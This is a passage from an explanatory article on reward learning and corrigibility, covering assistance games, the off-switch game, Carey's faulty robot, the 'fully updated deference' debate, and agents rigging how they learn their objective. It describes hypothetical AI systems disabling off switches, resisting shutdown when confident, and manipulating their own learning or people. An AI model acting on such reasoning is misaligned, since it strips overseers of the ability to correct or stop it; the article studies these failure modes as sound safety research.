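The program therefore asks her to choose between two reward functions that both ignore layovers. One would buy a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. She wouldn't want either, but she prefers the second, so the program learns that she would pay at least $2 more to fly by day. Asking her to pick the best of ten reward functions has only ten possible answers, but comparing them in pairs can reveal their complete order, out of 3,628,800 possible orders. The program looks for the question that should tell it most about the true reward, and avoids those where her answer would be mostly noise.

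In tests with simulated designers, about five questions with only a few options each were enough to produce better choices in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design. In another test, the true reward wasn't among the candidates, because it depended on combinations of features and the program assumed a plain weighted sum. The program's uncertainty became fairly low, but its regret was still high.

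Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge that their questions can't reveal the weight on lava if the training environment has none, since Alice's answers depend only on how the robot would behave in that environment. Someone has to show her an environment that contains lava. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He, 2021), the robot looks for environments where the current reward might fail and shows them to the designer during development. In a simplified driving task, this improved the car's behavior in new environments more quickly. In *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023), the robot collects the environments it meets in use and asks about them in batches, so it can learn about terrain it has never seen before. It plans cautiously until it has the answers.

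The robot could also ask on the spot. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), an agent asks a mentor what to do whenever its situation isn't similar to any it has experienced. Under standard assumptions, it does nearly as well as the mentor and needs less and less help, even though some errors are irreparable. But the agent has to recognize that a situation is unfamiliar, and the robot won't ask about lava if its classifier labels lava as dirt and it judges similarity by those labels.

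## The off switch: a machine that knows it does not know what people want

Alice writes a reward function, perhaps answers some questions about it, and leaves the robot to work out what she meant. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead puts the person and the robot in the same world, where each can see what the other does and respond. Most later work calls this setup an assistance game. The robot's reward depends on what the person wants, but the robot never observes that reward, so it has to learn what to do from the person's behavior.

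### Two players with one objective

An assistance game has two players, a human and a robot, and consists of:

- a set of states, with both players seeing the present state s;
- an action h for the human and an action a for the robot at each step, which both players see;
- the probability T(s′ | s, h, a) of each next state;
- a parameter θ that stands for what the human wants, which only the human sees;
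- a reward function R(s, h, a; θ), which gives both players the same reward;
- a prior over the starting state and θ, which both players know;
- a discount rate γ.

The robot knows everything about the reward function except the value of θ. In the dinner example, θ might be how much the family would mind losing the cat. The robot can share a person's reward function without having the same tastes. If it sees someone go to the coffee machine every morning, it should bring that person coffee rather than want coffee for itself.

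The human gains when the robot learns θ, and so has a reason to teach it. In one of the paper's examples, the players make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The human goes first and makes two items. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52 and the robot starts out thinking every value equally likely. A human working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1. From two paperclips, the robot would infer only that θ was above 0.5, and it would make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the human instead makes one of each, the robot infers that θ is about 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50, so the human loses 0.04 on the first two items but gains 3.2 on the robot's.

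Games in which several players have private information are usually very hard to solve, because each player has to consider everything the others might have seen. Here the only private information is θ, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues can turn the game into a problem for one decision-maker, a partially observed Markov decision process (POMDP). They imagine a coordinator who sees everything both players do but can't see θ. The coordinator tells the robot what to do and gives the human a rule to follow for each possible θ. With 100 states and 10 possible values of θ, the POMDP has 1,000 hidden states. At least one optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's posterior over θ, so the robot doesn't need to remember the whole game.

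### The off-switch game

A robot with a fixed objective has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even if nobody gave it a survival instinct. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) used a very small assistance game to work out when uncertainty about the objective removes that reason.

The robot is considering an action worth U to the human. The human knows U, while the robot has only probabilities for it. The robot moves first and has three options:

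- **Act.** It goes ahead without letting the human intervene, for example by disabling its off switch. This is worth U.
- **Switch itself off.** This is worth 0.
- **Defer.** It announces the action and waits. The human either allows it, which is worth U, or switches the robot off, which is worth 0.

Suppose the robot thinks U is +4 with probability 0.6 and −5 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 5 = 0.4 on average. A human who never makes mistakes would allow the action if it was worth +4 and press the switch if it was worth −5, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 4 = 2.4. The robot therefore leaves its switch alone, even though it expects the action to do more good than harm.

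If the human never makes mistakes, the advantage of deferring over the next best option is the smaller of the expected gain from cases where the action is good (here 2.4) and the expected loss from cases where it is bad (here 2.0). Neither amount can be negative, so deferring is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better if the robot assigns some probability to both kinds of case. The human's choice is free information, which can't lower the expected value of a decision.

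The argument holds only if the human's choice depends on U. If the human decided by tossing a coin, deferring would be worth 0.2, halfway between the values of acting and switching off. The robot would then do better to act, and it would have a reason to stop the human from switching it off.

### When the human makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't let the toddler switch it off, because it already knows quite well what to do and the toddler's decision would give it almost no information.

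Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, derive a formula for the value of deferring to someone who makes mistakes. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, deferring in the example is worth

0.6 × 4 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 5 × e = 2.4 − 4.4e.

This exceeds 0.4, the value of acting, if e is below about 0.45. That limit falls quickly as the robot becomes more confident that the action is good.

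| Robot's probability that U is +4 | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Deferring is best if e is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 2.4 − 4.4e | 0.45 |
| 0.95 | 3.55 | 3.8 − 4.05e | 0.06 |
| 0.999 | 3.991 | 3.996 − 4.001e | 0.00125 |

A robot that is certain defers only to a human who is never wrong.

Suppose e is 0.1 and the robot sees the human reach for the switch. If the robot had given +4 a probability of 0.6, Bayes' rule lowers that to 0.14. The action then has an expected value of −3.7, so the robot's best choice is to stop. If the probability was 0.95, it falls only to 0.68, and the action still has an expected value of 1.1, so the robot's best choice is to carry on. In an assistance game, pressing the switch is evidence about the objective, and a strong enough prior belief can outweigh it.

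The formula also allows different error rates for good and bad actions. If the human stops a good action with probability f and allows a bad one with probability g, deferring is worth 2.4(1 − f) − 2g. Someone who approves everything has f = 0 and g = 1, so deferring is worth 0.4, the same as acting. The robot then loses nothing by asking, but the human doesn't stop any bad actions.

People may be more careful when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this by making the probability that the human allows an action 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means more random choices. If the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring is

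σ²D − |μ|C.

D is the average rate at which the human's probability of allowing the action rises with U, and C is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because the human's choice depends on U. The second is what it would lose if the human overruled it at random with probability C.

Raising σ² favors deferring, but a robot that knows nothing about what people want can't tell which action to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that the robot is most useful when it is exactly as uncertain as its evidence warrants. Exaggerating its uncertainty reduces its usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from.

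### A plus sign instead of a minus

These results assume that the robot has the right prior and that its reward function is correct apart from the unknown θ. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows what can happen when a programmer makes a mistake. In its example, θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky action worth 2 − 52θ, which is either 2 or −50. But in one robot in ten, the programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus sign.

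The faulty robot assigns the risky action a value of 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the human recommends. In 5 percent of cases the robot is faulty and θ is 1, and these cases lower the average payoff by 2.5. The other 95 percent can raise it by at most 1.9, so people would be better off without the robot.

An off switch doesn't change this. When the human tells the faulty robot to shut down, the robot may learn something about θ, but it compares 0 for shutting down with 2 or 54 for continuing, so no value of θ gives it a reason to obey. The robot is uncertain about its objective, but the error is in a part it treats as certain.

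Carey then considers a robot that obeys a shutdown command automatically. The human can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it does anything else. This policy earns 0.9 on average, but it fails once the faulty robot finds a route where nobody can press the button. Carey also tries rewarding the robot for shutting down. If the reward is large, robots that work properly shut down too. If it exactly matches what the robot expects to lose by shutting down, the robot is indifferent, and any small benefit from taking the button apart is enough to make it do so.

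Carey concludes that people need a small shutdown module with code they can verify, which works even when much of the rest of the system is wrong. The robot would also need a reason to keep the module. *Human Control* (2023) sets out demanding conditions that would guarantee obedience without such a module. For example, the human must never request a shutdown unnecessarily, and the robot must know everything the human has observed.

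*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes relying on several separate objectives in strict order instead of on uncertainty. The agent considers its task only after satisfying the objectives that protect the off switch and rule out tampering with rewards. As with the taxi designer who wouldn't trade any safety for punctuality, a single number can't express these priorities. The designer must also define correctly what counts as tampering.

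### Does deference run out?

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about U only from whether the human presses the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this into a general objection to using uncertainty to keep an agent under control.

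The Astral Codex Ten post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives a version of the off-switch problem in which a powerful AI thinks people want either blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer shouts and lunges for the off switch. The AI rules out blue paperclips but can't tell which of the other two people want.

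Let's score each outcome from 0 to 1. If the AI makes half red paperclips and half yellow staples, it scores 0.5 whichever one people want. Suppose people left to themselves would make the right thing less efficiently and score 0.7. Shutting down is then better than guessing. But the AI could avoid being switched off, find out whether people want paperclips or staples, and make only those. This would score nearly 1, so an AI that maximizes expected reward would resist shutdown.

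People get what they want if it is one of the two. If they want neither, none of the AI's hypotheses covers that case, and more evidence won't add one that does. Eventually the AI will expect to learn nothing more that is worth the effort. It will then maximize the average of its remaining candidates, like the dinner robot with the dead phone line, and will have the same reason to resist correction as an agent with a fixed objective. Arbital adds that an intelligent agent can foresee this, and so has a reason from the beginning to protect itself.

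The AI defers only because it believes that people act on what they want, and if they do, their behavior is evidence of what they want. If the designer made the AI believe that it can't learn people's wishes by watching them, the AI would lose its reason to defer.

Astral Codex Ten published replies from Russell and answers from Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where the objection originated. Russell's main reply is that the disaster requires a prior that gives zero probability to everything except a few colors of office supplies. If the prior left out people's exact objective but included one that would give them 99.9 percent of its value, they would probably still be far better off than on their own. He also argues that "do nothing and keep observing" is an action like any other, so unless the AI is sure that people would allow that action, it should announce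 it and wait for an answer.

The second reply depends on the first. In the example above, an AI that is 99.9 percent sure that continuing is good will accept a refusal only from someone who errs less than once in 800 decisions. If the AI's prior leaves out the true objective, it may become that confident and be wrong.

Yudkowsky thinks this would happen. He expects any learning rule that anyone can state today to settle on an average far from human values. With a perfect rule, nobody would need to switch the AI off, but it still wouldn't let itself be switched off. Uncertainty therefore works best as a safeguard while an AI has a lot to learn and its prior includes something close to the truth, whereas an off switch is supposed to work even when neither condition holds.

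### Who supplies the prior?

Designers turn to assistance games because they can't write down what people want, but they still have to write the prior and the rules for interpreting behavior. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of someone who spends the day writing and deleting the same article while cursing at the keyboard. An AI could conclude that this person wants to delete articles or that they want a better article. A designer has to decide how the AI should choose between such explanations, so the difficulty seems to have shifted from specifying what people want to specifying how to infer it.

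Russell argues that this is progress, just as it would be progress to write down an algorithm and prove it correct when asked for the square root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky agrees that a correct rule for learning preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves, but he doesn't think anybody has one. Russell's comparison also depends on having a way to check the answer. Anyone can check a square root by squaring it, but there is no equally simple check on an AI's estimate of what people want.

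Even the off-switch game requires such a choice, because a designer has to set e. A car with e set for an adult's judgment will stop on the highway when the toddler presses the switch, while a car with e set for a toddler's judgment may ignore an adult who has seen something in the road.

### Building a house without seeing the plan

Most researchers who solved assistance games before 2025 used about ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant for a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. In their version of Minecraft, a block-building video game, a person builds a house on an 11 by 10 by 10 grid. Only the person can see the plan of the finished house. Both players can move, place blocks and break them, and both receive +1 for each correct change and −1 for each wrong one.

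Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts a policy using the rewards it earns. They tested it with a simulated person who, working alone, completed 70.8 percent of a house and placed or broke 200 blocks. The basic PPO assistant built none of the house, because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong and it learned to do almost nothing. The best version, which had extra training signals, built 7.2 percent. One change was to reward the assistant only for its own blocks. The researchers warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by preventing the person from building.

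AssistanceZero, their own algorithm, extends AlphaZero, which searches through possible moves using the rules of the game. In the building game, the assistant isn't told what the person will do next or which blocks are correct, so its neural network also predicts the person's next action and the probability of each type of block at each location. The search uses these predictions to estimate the expected reward of an action. If the network gives wood a probability of 0.7 at an empty location, placing wood there is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If the probability is 0.4, placing wood is worth −0.2, and the assistant does better to wait and watch. The simulator has the plan during training, so it can correct the network's predictions afterwards.

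With AssistanceZero, the assistant built 27 percent of the house, and the simulated person's actions fell from 200 to 158. Together they completed 79.8 percent. The trained assistant did just as well without searching, so its advantage over PPO didn't come from extra computation during play.

The assistant also needed a realistic simulated person to train with, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight. Real people completed 42 percent of a house in five minutes. In the same time, simulated people who maximized reward completed at least 96 percent, and those who imitated recordings of five real people completed at most 18 percent. The researchers chose one that combined imitation with search and completed 44 percent.

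They used this simulated person to compare AssistanceZero with two methods modeled on the training of language models. One assistant learned to predict what the person would do next and did it when confident, much as autocomplete does. The other then learned to imitate an expert human assistant. The person needed 245 actions when working alone, and 240 and 241 with these two assistants, which each built less than 3 percent of the house. With AssistanceZero, the person needed 179 actions, and the assistant built 26 percent of the house.

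In a study with real people, each participant built the same house five times. After a practice round, they worked alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert, in random order. They rated helpfulness on a five-point scale, giving the imitation-trained assistant an average of 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. When it had placed several wrong blocks and the participant broke one or two, it broke the rest.

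Breaking a block acts as a small off switch here, and the assistant treats it as evidence about the plan. But the game avoids most of the difficulties Carey and Yudkowsky raise. The goal is always a house like those in the training data, the reward function is exactly right once the plan is known, and a wrong guess affects only one block. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models this way, with a written task or a set of hidden software tests in place of the plan. Someone would still have to choose the tasks, the simulated user and the judge.

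### How hard are assistance games to solve?

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient learning methods with guarantees for repeated assistance games. In each round, the human has a preference, which may change between rounds, and takes an action. The assistant sees only the action and responds. With ten preferences, ten human actions and ten responses, there are 10²⁰ possible pairs of policies, too many to try them all.

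The assistant's policy is like a menu that lists one response for each human action, and the human chooses from it according to the day's preference. An extra item helps less when the menu already has many good ones. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use this property to guarantee at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the reward that the best pair of policies would earn (e here is the constant 2.718). The players lose some further reward while they learn, but over T rounds this loss grows only about as fast as T^(3/4), so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

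They also prove that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomized algorithms exist for a huge class of problems that most computer scientists think have none. This limit applies to the worst case, and many games may be easier. The guarantee requires the human to follow a learning algorithm too and the assistant to observe the true reward after every round, neither of which the original game provides.

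*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) identifies a class of much easier games, which a robot can solve exactly because a single human action can reveal the goal without losing any reward. In the paper's example, a person and a robot have stacked one block on another and will each add one more. The person wants either a wide shape, which needs two blocks at the sides, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top.

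Suppose the person wants the wide shape and puts a block at the side. A literal-minded robot assumes that people act as they would if they were working alone. Someone who wanted the tall shape would be equally likely to start at the side or on top, so the robot's probability for the wide shape rises from b to only 2b/(1 + b). If b is 0.2, it rises to 1/3. The tall shape is still more likely, so the robot puts its block on top, completing the tall shape. Starting on top would also have produced the tall shape, so if b is below 1/3, the person can't get the wide shape whatever they do.

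A robot that expects people to give hints instead reasons that someone who wanted the tall shape would have started on top, because after a block at the side the robot might have added another at the side. So a block at the side must mean the person wants the wide shape. If the person is fully rational, the robot becomes certain after one action, even if b was 0.01. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that the players then do as well as if the robot had known the goal from the start.

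This partly answers the worry about bad priors, since the hint-reading robot can recover from a very low probability for the true goal. But the method needs each goal to have a different best action, because an action that suits several goals only partly identifies the right one. It also needs b to be above zero. If the person wants a shape that the robot has never considered, the robot cannot learn this from any placement of a block.

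## The lost game: whether wishes can be read from behaviour

An assistance game treats what people do as evidence of what they want, but people often fail to get what they want. In March 2016 the Go champion Lee Sedol lost four of his five games against AlphaGo. Their games couldn't end in a draw, so one color must be able to win from the start with perfect play. Lee lost with both colors, so in at least one game he had a winning position and made a move that lost it.

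A machine that judged by that move alone might conclude that he wanted to lose. He plainly didn't, since after winning the fourth game he said that he "would not trade it for anything else in the world" (Fortune, 2016). The fifth game is harder to interpret. Blue Roof Politics' *Lee Se-dol, Go Champion, Looks Back on Defeating AI*, which describes his memoir, reports that Lee had won the fourth with a move meant to make the computer miscalculate, one he wouldn't have played against a person. He felt he had cheated, so he played the fifth game straight and lost. He lost partly because of how he wanted to play and partly because of what he couldn't do, and an observer couldn't separate the two from the moves alone.

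### Working back from behavior to reward

Inverse reinforcement learning reverses the usual process. It starts with someone's behavior and looks for the reward function behind it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assumed that the behavior was optimal and described every reward function that would make it so. In each state, taking the expert's action must be worth at least as much as taking any other action a and then going back to the expert's policy. If each state has its own reward, this means

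(P* − Pₐ)(I − γP*)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

R is the list of rewards. P* and Pₐ are tables of the probabilities of moving between states, P* under the expert's action and Pₐ under action a. The expression (I − γP*)⁻¹R is the expert's expected return from each state.

A reward of 0 in every state always satisfies this condition, because every action is then worth 0. "Lee didn't care what happened" therefore fits every game he played or might have played. Ng and Russell dealt with this by favoring rewards under which a single departure from the expert's policy reduces expected reward as much as possible, a sensible preference that doesn't come from the data.

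It also doesn't help with someone who makes mistakes. Later methods usually allow for random errors and assume that serious ones are rarer, as inverse reward design did for Alice. But people also make the same mistake repeatedly. If errors are assumed to be random, a player who misjudges one kind of position every time looks like someone who wants to lose from it.

### A planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can infer without knowing how rational the person is. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which is whatever turns the reward function into a policy π, biases included:

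π = p(R).

Suppose an observer knows exactly what a person would do in every situation, which is the person's policy, π. The observer still cannot rule out any reward function, because the person's planner (the procedure that turns a reward function into a policy) might ignore rewards and always output π.

Reversing both parts gives a more troubling alternative. Let −p be the planner that treats each reward function as p would treat its negative, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

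(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

A perfectly rational player who wants to win therefore makes the same moves as a perfectly irrational player who wants to lose. They also give the same interviews, since what a player tells reporters is part of his behavior. Watching them in more situations wouldn't help, because they would behave the same way in all of them. Like the boat with its mirror worlds, an agent that has to act on such evidence can't avoid a large worst-case regret.

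We can't find the right explanation here by preferring the simpler one, as scientists often do when explanations fit equally well. For example, suppose a player always has two moves, one that wins and one that loses. He plays the winning move in easy positions and the losing move in hard ones. At least four explanations fit his behaviour.

| What he wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| To win | Picks the best move for his purpose in easy positions and the worst in hard ones |
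| To lose | Picks the worst move for his purpose in easy positions and the best in hard ones |
| To win from easy positions and lose from hard ones | Always picks the best move for his purpose |
| Nothing | Plays the winning move in easy positions and the losing move in hard ones, whatever the reward |

These descriptions of the player would be about equally long as computer programs, since each has to tell easy positions from hard ones. Swapping a couple of signs is enough to change "wants to win" into "wants to lose". The program for a player who wants nothing might be the shortest, because it needs no reward function.

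Armstrong and Mindermann make the argument general. Running any correct explanation of a person's behaviour produces the person's policy, and a few extra lines of code turn that policy into an explanation in which the person wants nothing, or wants to do exactly what they do. These two explanations are therefore never much longer than the shortest one possible. A reasonable explanation is probably a good deal longer because it has to include the strength of each bias, though they argue for this rather than prove it. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

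A program's length depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the reasonable explanation is one character long, but they would first need to know which explanation is the reasonable one.

### How much a modest assumption settles

People judge each other's wishes all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few of them, plus enough data, would be sufficient to infer a person's wishes from behaviour.

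*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes resource rationality, the assumption that people make good use of limited time and thinking power. In the two-move example, this supports the explanation that the player wants to win. Finding the winning move in a hard position takes a lot of calculation, so someone who wants to win but can't calculate far will fail there and succeed in easy positions. Someone who wanted to lose should also find it easiest to do so in easy positions, yet this player wins all of those. The assumption also counts against the explanation that he wants nothing, since he would then have no reason to think for hours about a move.

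Assuming that players are good at getting what they want doesn't rule out a player who wants to win from easy positions and lose from hard ones, because he gets what he wants every time. To rule him out, we need a further assumption about wishes, such as that people don't stop wanting to win when a game gets difficult.

Another approach is to look at how someone reaches a decision. In a poker example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice holds a full house that loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been betting confidently. She calls rather than folding. She may want his money and have judged from the odds that she would probably win. Or she may be attracted to him, want to flatter him with a big win, and have judged from his confidence that she would probably lose. In this hand the two reward functions are exact opposites. If Alice were a computer program,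 one could check whether she calls when the cards make her likely to win or when Bob's manner makes her likely to lose. But one would have to know what the program's variables stood for, and the parts of a human brain aren't labelled.

Armstrong and Mindermann compare the problem to David Hume's argument that no description of what is can establish what ought to be. Experiments on resource rationality don't solve this problem, because a psychologist has to decide what people were trying to achieve before finding that they use their attention well. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues defend the assumption partly on other grounds. They argue that it treats people as rational while forgiving their mistakes, and gives more weight to choices people have thought about for longer.

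People also disagree about what is rational. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. Few would dispute that Lee wanted to win, and a modest assumption is enough to establish it. In the fifth game, though, an observer would need to know how much of his chance of winning he would give up to avoid using a trick, and they can't work that out from resource rationality alone.

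### When several rewards will do

Even an observer who knows the planner can't always tell which reward function is right. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out how much ambiguity about the reward remains with unlimited data of each kind. An objective is identifiable if the data would single it out, and partially identifiable if they only narrow it down to a group of candidates.

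| Data | Changes to the reward function that the data can't reveal |
|---|---|
| The policy of a perfect player | Any that leave the same actions best |
| The policy of a player who makes costly mistakes less often | Potential shaping, and redistribution among the possible results of an action |
| The exact total reward for each complete run | Potential shaping that starts from 0, and any change to steps that can't happen |

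Potential shaping gives each state s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. If the discount factor γ is 1, for example, shaping might add 5 when a Go player captures a group of stones and subtract 5 when the game ends, so the total stays the same. Redistribution raises the reward for one possible result of an action and lowers it for another, keeping the action's average reward the same.

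A player who makes mistakes reveals more about what they want than a perfect one, because the frequency of a mistake shows how much reward it loses. In the usual formula for random errors, with β set to 1, a player who picks the worse of two moves 27 percent of the time loses 1 unit of reward each time they do so. If they pick it 12 percent of the time, they lose 2 units. This works only if people's errors follow the formula, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that such errors rarely would.

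Skalse and colleagues assume that a perfect player sometimes takes each of the equally good actions. A player with a reward of 0 everywhere would therefore try every move on the board, so the zero reward isn't a problem in their analysis.

The remaining ambiguity is harmless if every candidate reward function leads to the same result. A designer who only wants the best policy for the environment that produced the data can use any reward function that leaves the same actions best, and nearly every kind of data is enough to find one. Error-free comparisons between outcomes are an exception because they only rank the outcomes. The rules of chess similarly rank a win above a draw and a draw above a loss, but they don't settle what gamble between a win and a loss is worth as much as a draw.

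The ambiguity can be disastrous in a different environment. Suppose an action leads to x or y equally often, and the true reward is 1 either way. A learned reward of 101 for x and −99 for y has the same average, so a demonstrator's behavior can't rule it out. In a new environment where the action leads to x nine times in ten, the learned reward averages 0.9 × 101 − 0.1 × 99 = 81, while the true reward is still 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that the learned average could be any number for every action whose results have different probabilities in the new environment.

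The proof requires rewards that depend on an action's result as well as the action itself. Data from several environments would also reduce this kind of ambiguity, but wouldn't separate a player who wants to win from his mirror image.

### An agent that steers what it learns

An agent that learns its objective while acting on it may be able to influence what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer as final. Becoming a banker brings a reward of 10 and becoming a doctor a reward of 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child will ask the mother to get the larger reward, and so chooses an objective instead of learning one.

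The child would ask her even if asking reduced the reward by 1 unit under both objectives, because 10 − 1 is still more than 1. Asking would then be wasteful under both objectives, but the child would do it anyway to get the objective that is easier to satisfy.

Armstrong and colleagues define two conditions that a learning process should meet:

- **Unriggable.** The average of the objectives the agent might end up with, weighted by their probabilities, is the same whatever the agent does.
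- **Uninfluenceable.** Facts about the environment determine the probability of each objective, and the agent's actions can only help it find out those facts.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. An unriggable process stops the agent from making choices that are certain to be worse under every objective, but it doesn't prevent all manipulation. Suppose an agent is about to play chess, and a coin toss decides its color. The agent gets a reward if its own side wins, but before the toss it can reverse the rule so that it gets a reward if the other side wins. Either way, there is a one-half chance that the rule rewards a white win, so the process is unriggable. The agent still reverses the rule, because it can then get the reward by losing on purpose, which is much easier than winning.

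Everitt and Hutter's constraint on the chess agent with an adjustable sensor resembles the first condition, in that the agent can't expect its own action to shift its beliefs in either direction. The chess coin shows why a designer would want the second condition.

Armstrong and colleagues also put the career example on a small grid, with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south and a parent on either side. The agent lost 0.1 reward for each step. They took the mother's answer as the correct objective and compared the trained agent with one whose learning was uninfluenceable.

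| What the parents will say | What the influenceable agent does | Its true reward | True reward of the uninfluenceable agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor", and the agent knows it | Walks to the mother to hear the answer, then collects the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor", and the agent knows it | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | Asks the father, who is closer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

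When both parents would say "doctor", the agent can predict their answer but updates its objective only after hearing it. If it stays away, it keeps a weight of one half on each objective and expects a reward of 4.9.

The remedy is to base the objective on something the agent can't affect. An agent told to maximize whatever reward someone writes in an envelope an hour from now can write the reward itself. If it is told instead to maximize the reward that someone would have written had the agent never been switched on, it gains nothing by writing in the envelope. Any learning process can be changed in this way, but the designer has to define the imaginary case precisely, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". Armstrong and colleagues add that a process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable, so designers have to choose between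 this protection and being able to correct the process later.

An assistance game is uninfluenceable because θ is fixed before the robot acts. This protects a real person only if their wishes are also fixed. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell writes that algorithms selecting social media content to get more clicks learn to manipulate people into being more predictable. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that even a machine that knows someone's reward function could gain by overriding their choices. They write that a robot that best served human preferences "would take control away from an irrational ...".

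### Whether there is an objective to find

Before the fifth game, Lee may never have had to weigh winning against winning by a trick. If so, he had no settled preference between them for an observer to discover, and he formed one by deciding how to play. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think many preferences form this way. They propose that people first judge their options by separate values, such as fairness or success, then weigh those values against each other as far as they can, and only then choose. Sometimes people can't complete this weighing, which violates the completeness axiom. For example, someone may be unable to rank a democracy where they may end up poor against a country with material security but no political freedom.

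*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that preferences are constructed during interactions, including those with AI systems. A high score on satisfying people's stated preferences therefore doesn't show whether a system respected their wishes or shaped them.

One reply is to aim at what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. This keeps a single target when someone changes their mind because they have learned something. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that people's preferences also change without them becoming better informed. Someone might practice an art to come to appreciate it, or adapt to an oppressive situation until they no longer mind it. An assistant must then decide whether to serve the person's earlier or later preferences, and neither set is a more accurate version of the other.

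They would rather have an AI system follow standards suited to its role, which the people affected should negotiate. A good assistant, for example, would help someone think through a hard choice without trying to settle it for them. People's stated preferences would then be evidence about those standards. This is still a form of the reward-as-evidence view, but the evidence is about an agreed standard rather than an objective in someone's head.

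### Several people who disagree

A robot that works for a household has to combine several people's objectives. The economist John Harsanyi gave one argument for adding them up. If each person and the robot satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, and the robot prefers whatever all the people prefer, then its utility must be a weighted sum of the people's utilities. No one's behavior reveals the weights, so someone has to choose them.

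*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) shows that people also gain a reason to mislead the robot. Suppose Ann values soup at 0.5, pasta at 0.4 and curry at 0.1. The rest of her household is so evenly split between pasta and curry that the robot will cook pasta every night if she demonstrates pasta, and curry if she demonstrates soup. By pretending to like pasta best, she loses 0.1 for each meal she demonstrates and gains 0.3 for each meal the robot cooks. After ten demonstrations, her total gain exceeds her loss once the robot has cooked four meals.

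Fickinger and colleagues apply a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard to such games. When people care mostly about what the robot does after it has learned, almost no rule for choosing its behavior gives everyone a best strategy that doesn't depend on what the others do. The only deterministic exceptions are rules that allow only two possible outcomes and rules that let one person decide. Fickinger and colleagues propose a partial remedy in which people operate the robot themselves while it learns. This gives people less reason to lie, because anyone who demonstrates a dish they don't like has to eat it. The robot can also decide whose turn it is and how long the demonstrations last.

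Russell's essay lists changing preferences and conflicts between people among the open problems of his approach. Returning to fixed objectives wouldn't avoid these problems. A designer who writes the reward function by hand also has to decide whose wishes count and how much, and the machine then treats that decision as beyond doubt.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues grant that learning a reward function can work well for narrow tasks. People who are buying groceries, planning a trip or checking math homework can usually say how much money they would trade for quality, or how much time for comfort. But the researchers don't expect the approach to extend to a general-purpose assistant that helps the same person for years.

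## Chat assistants: a guess at preferences that becomes the score

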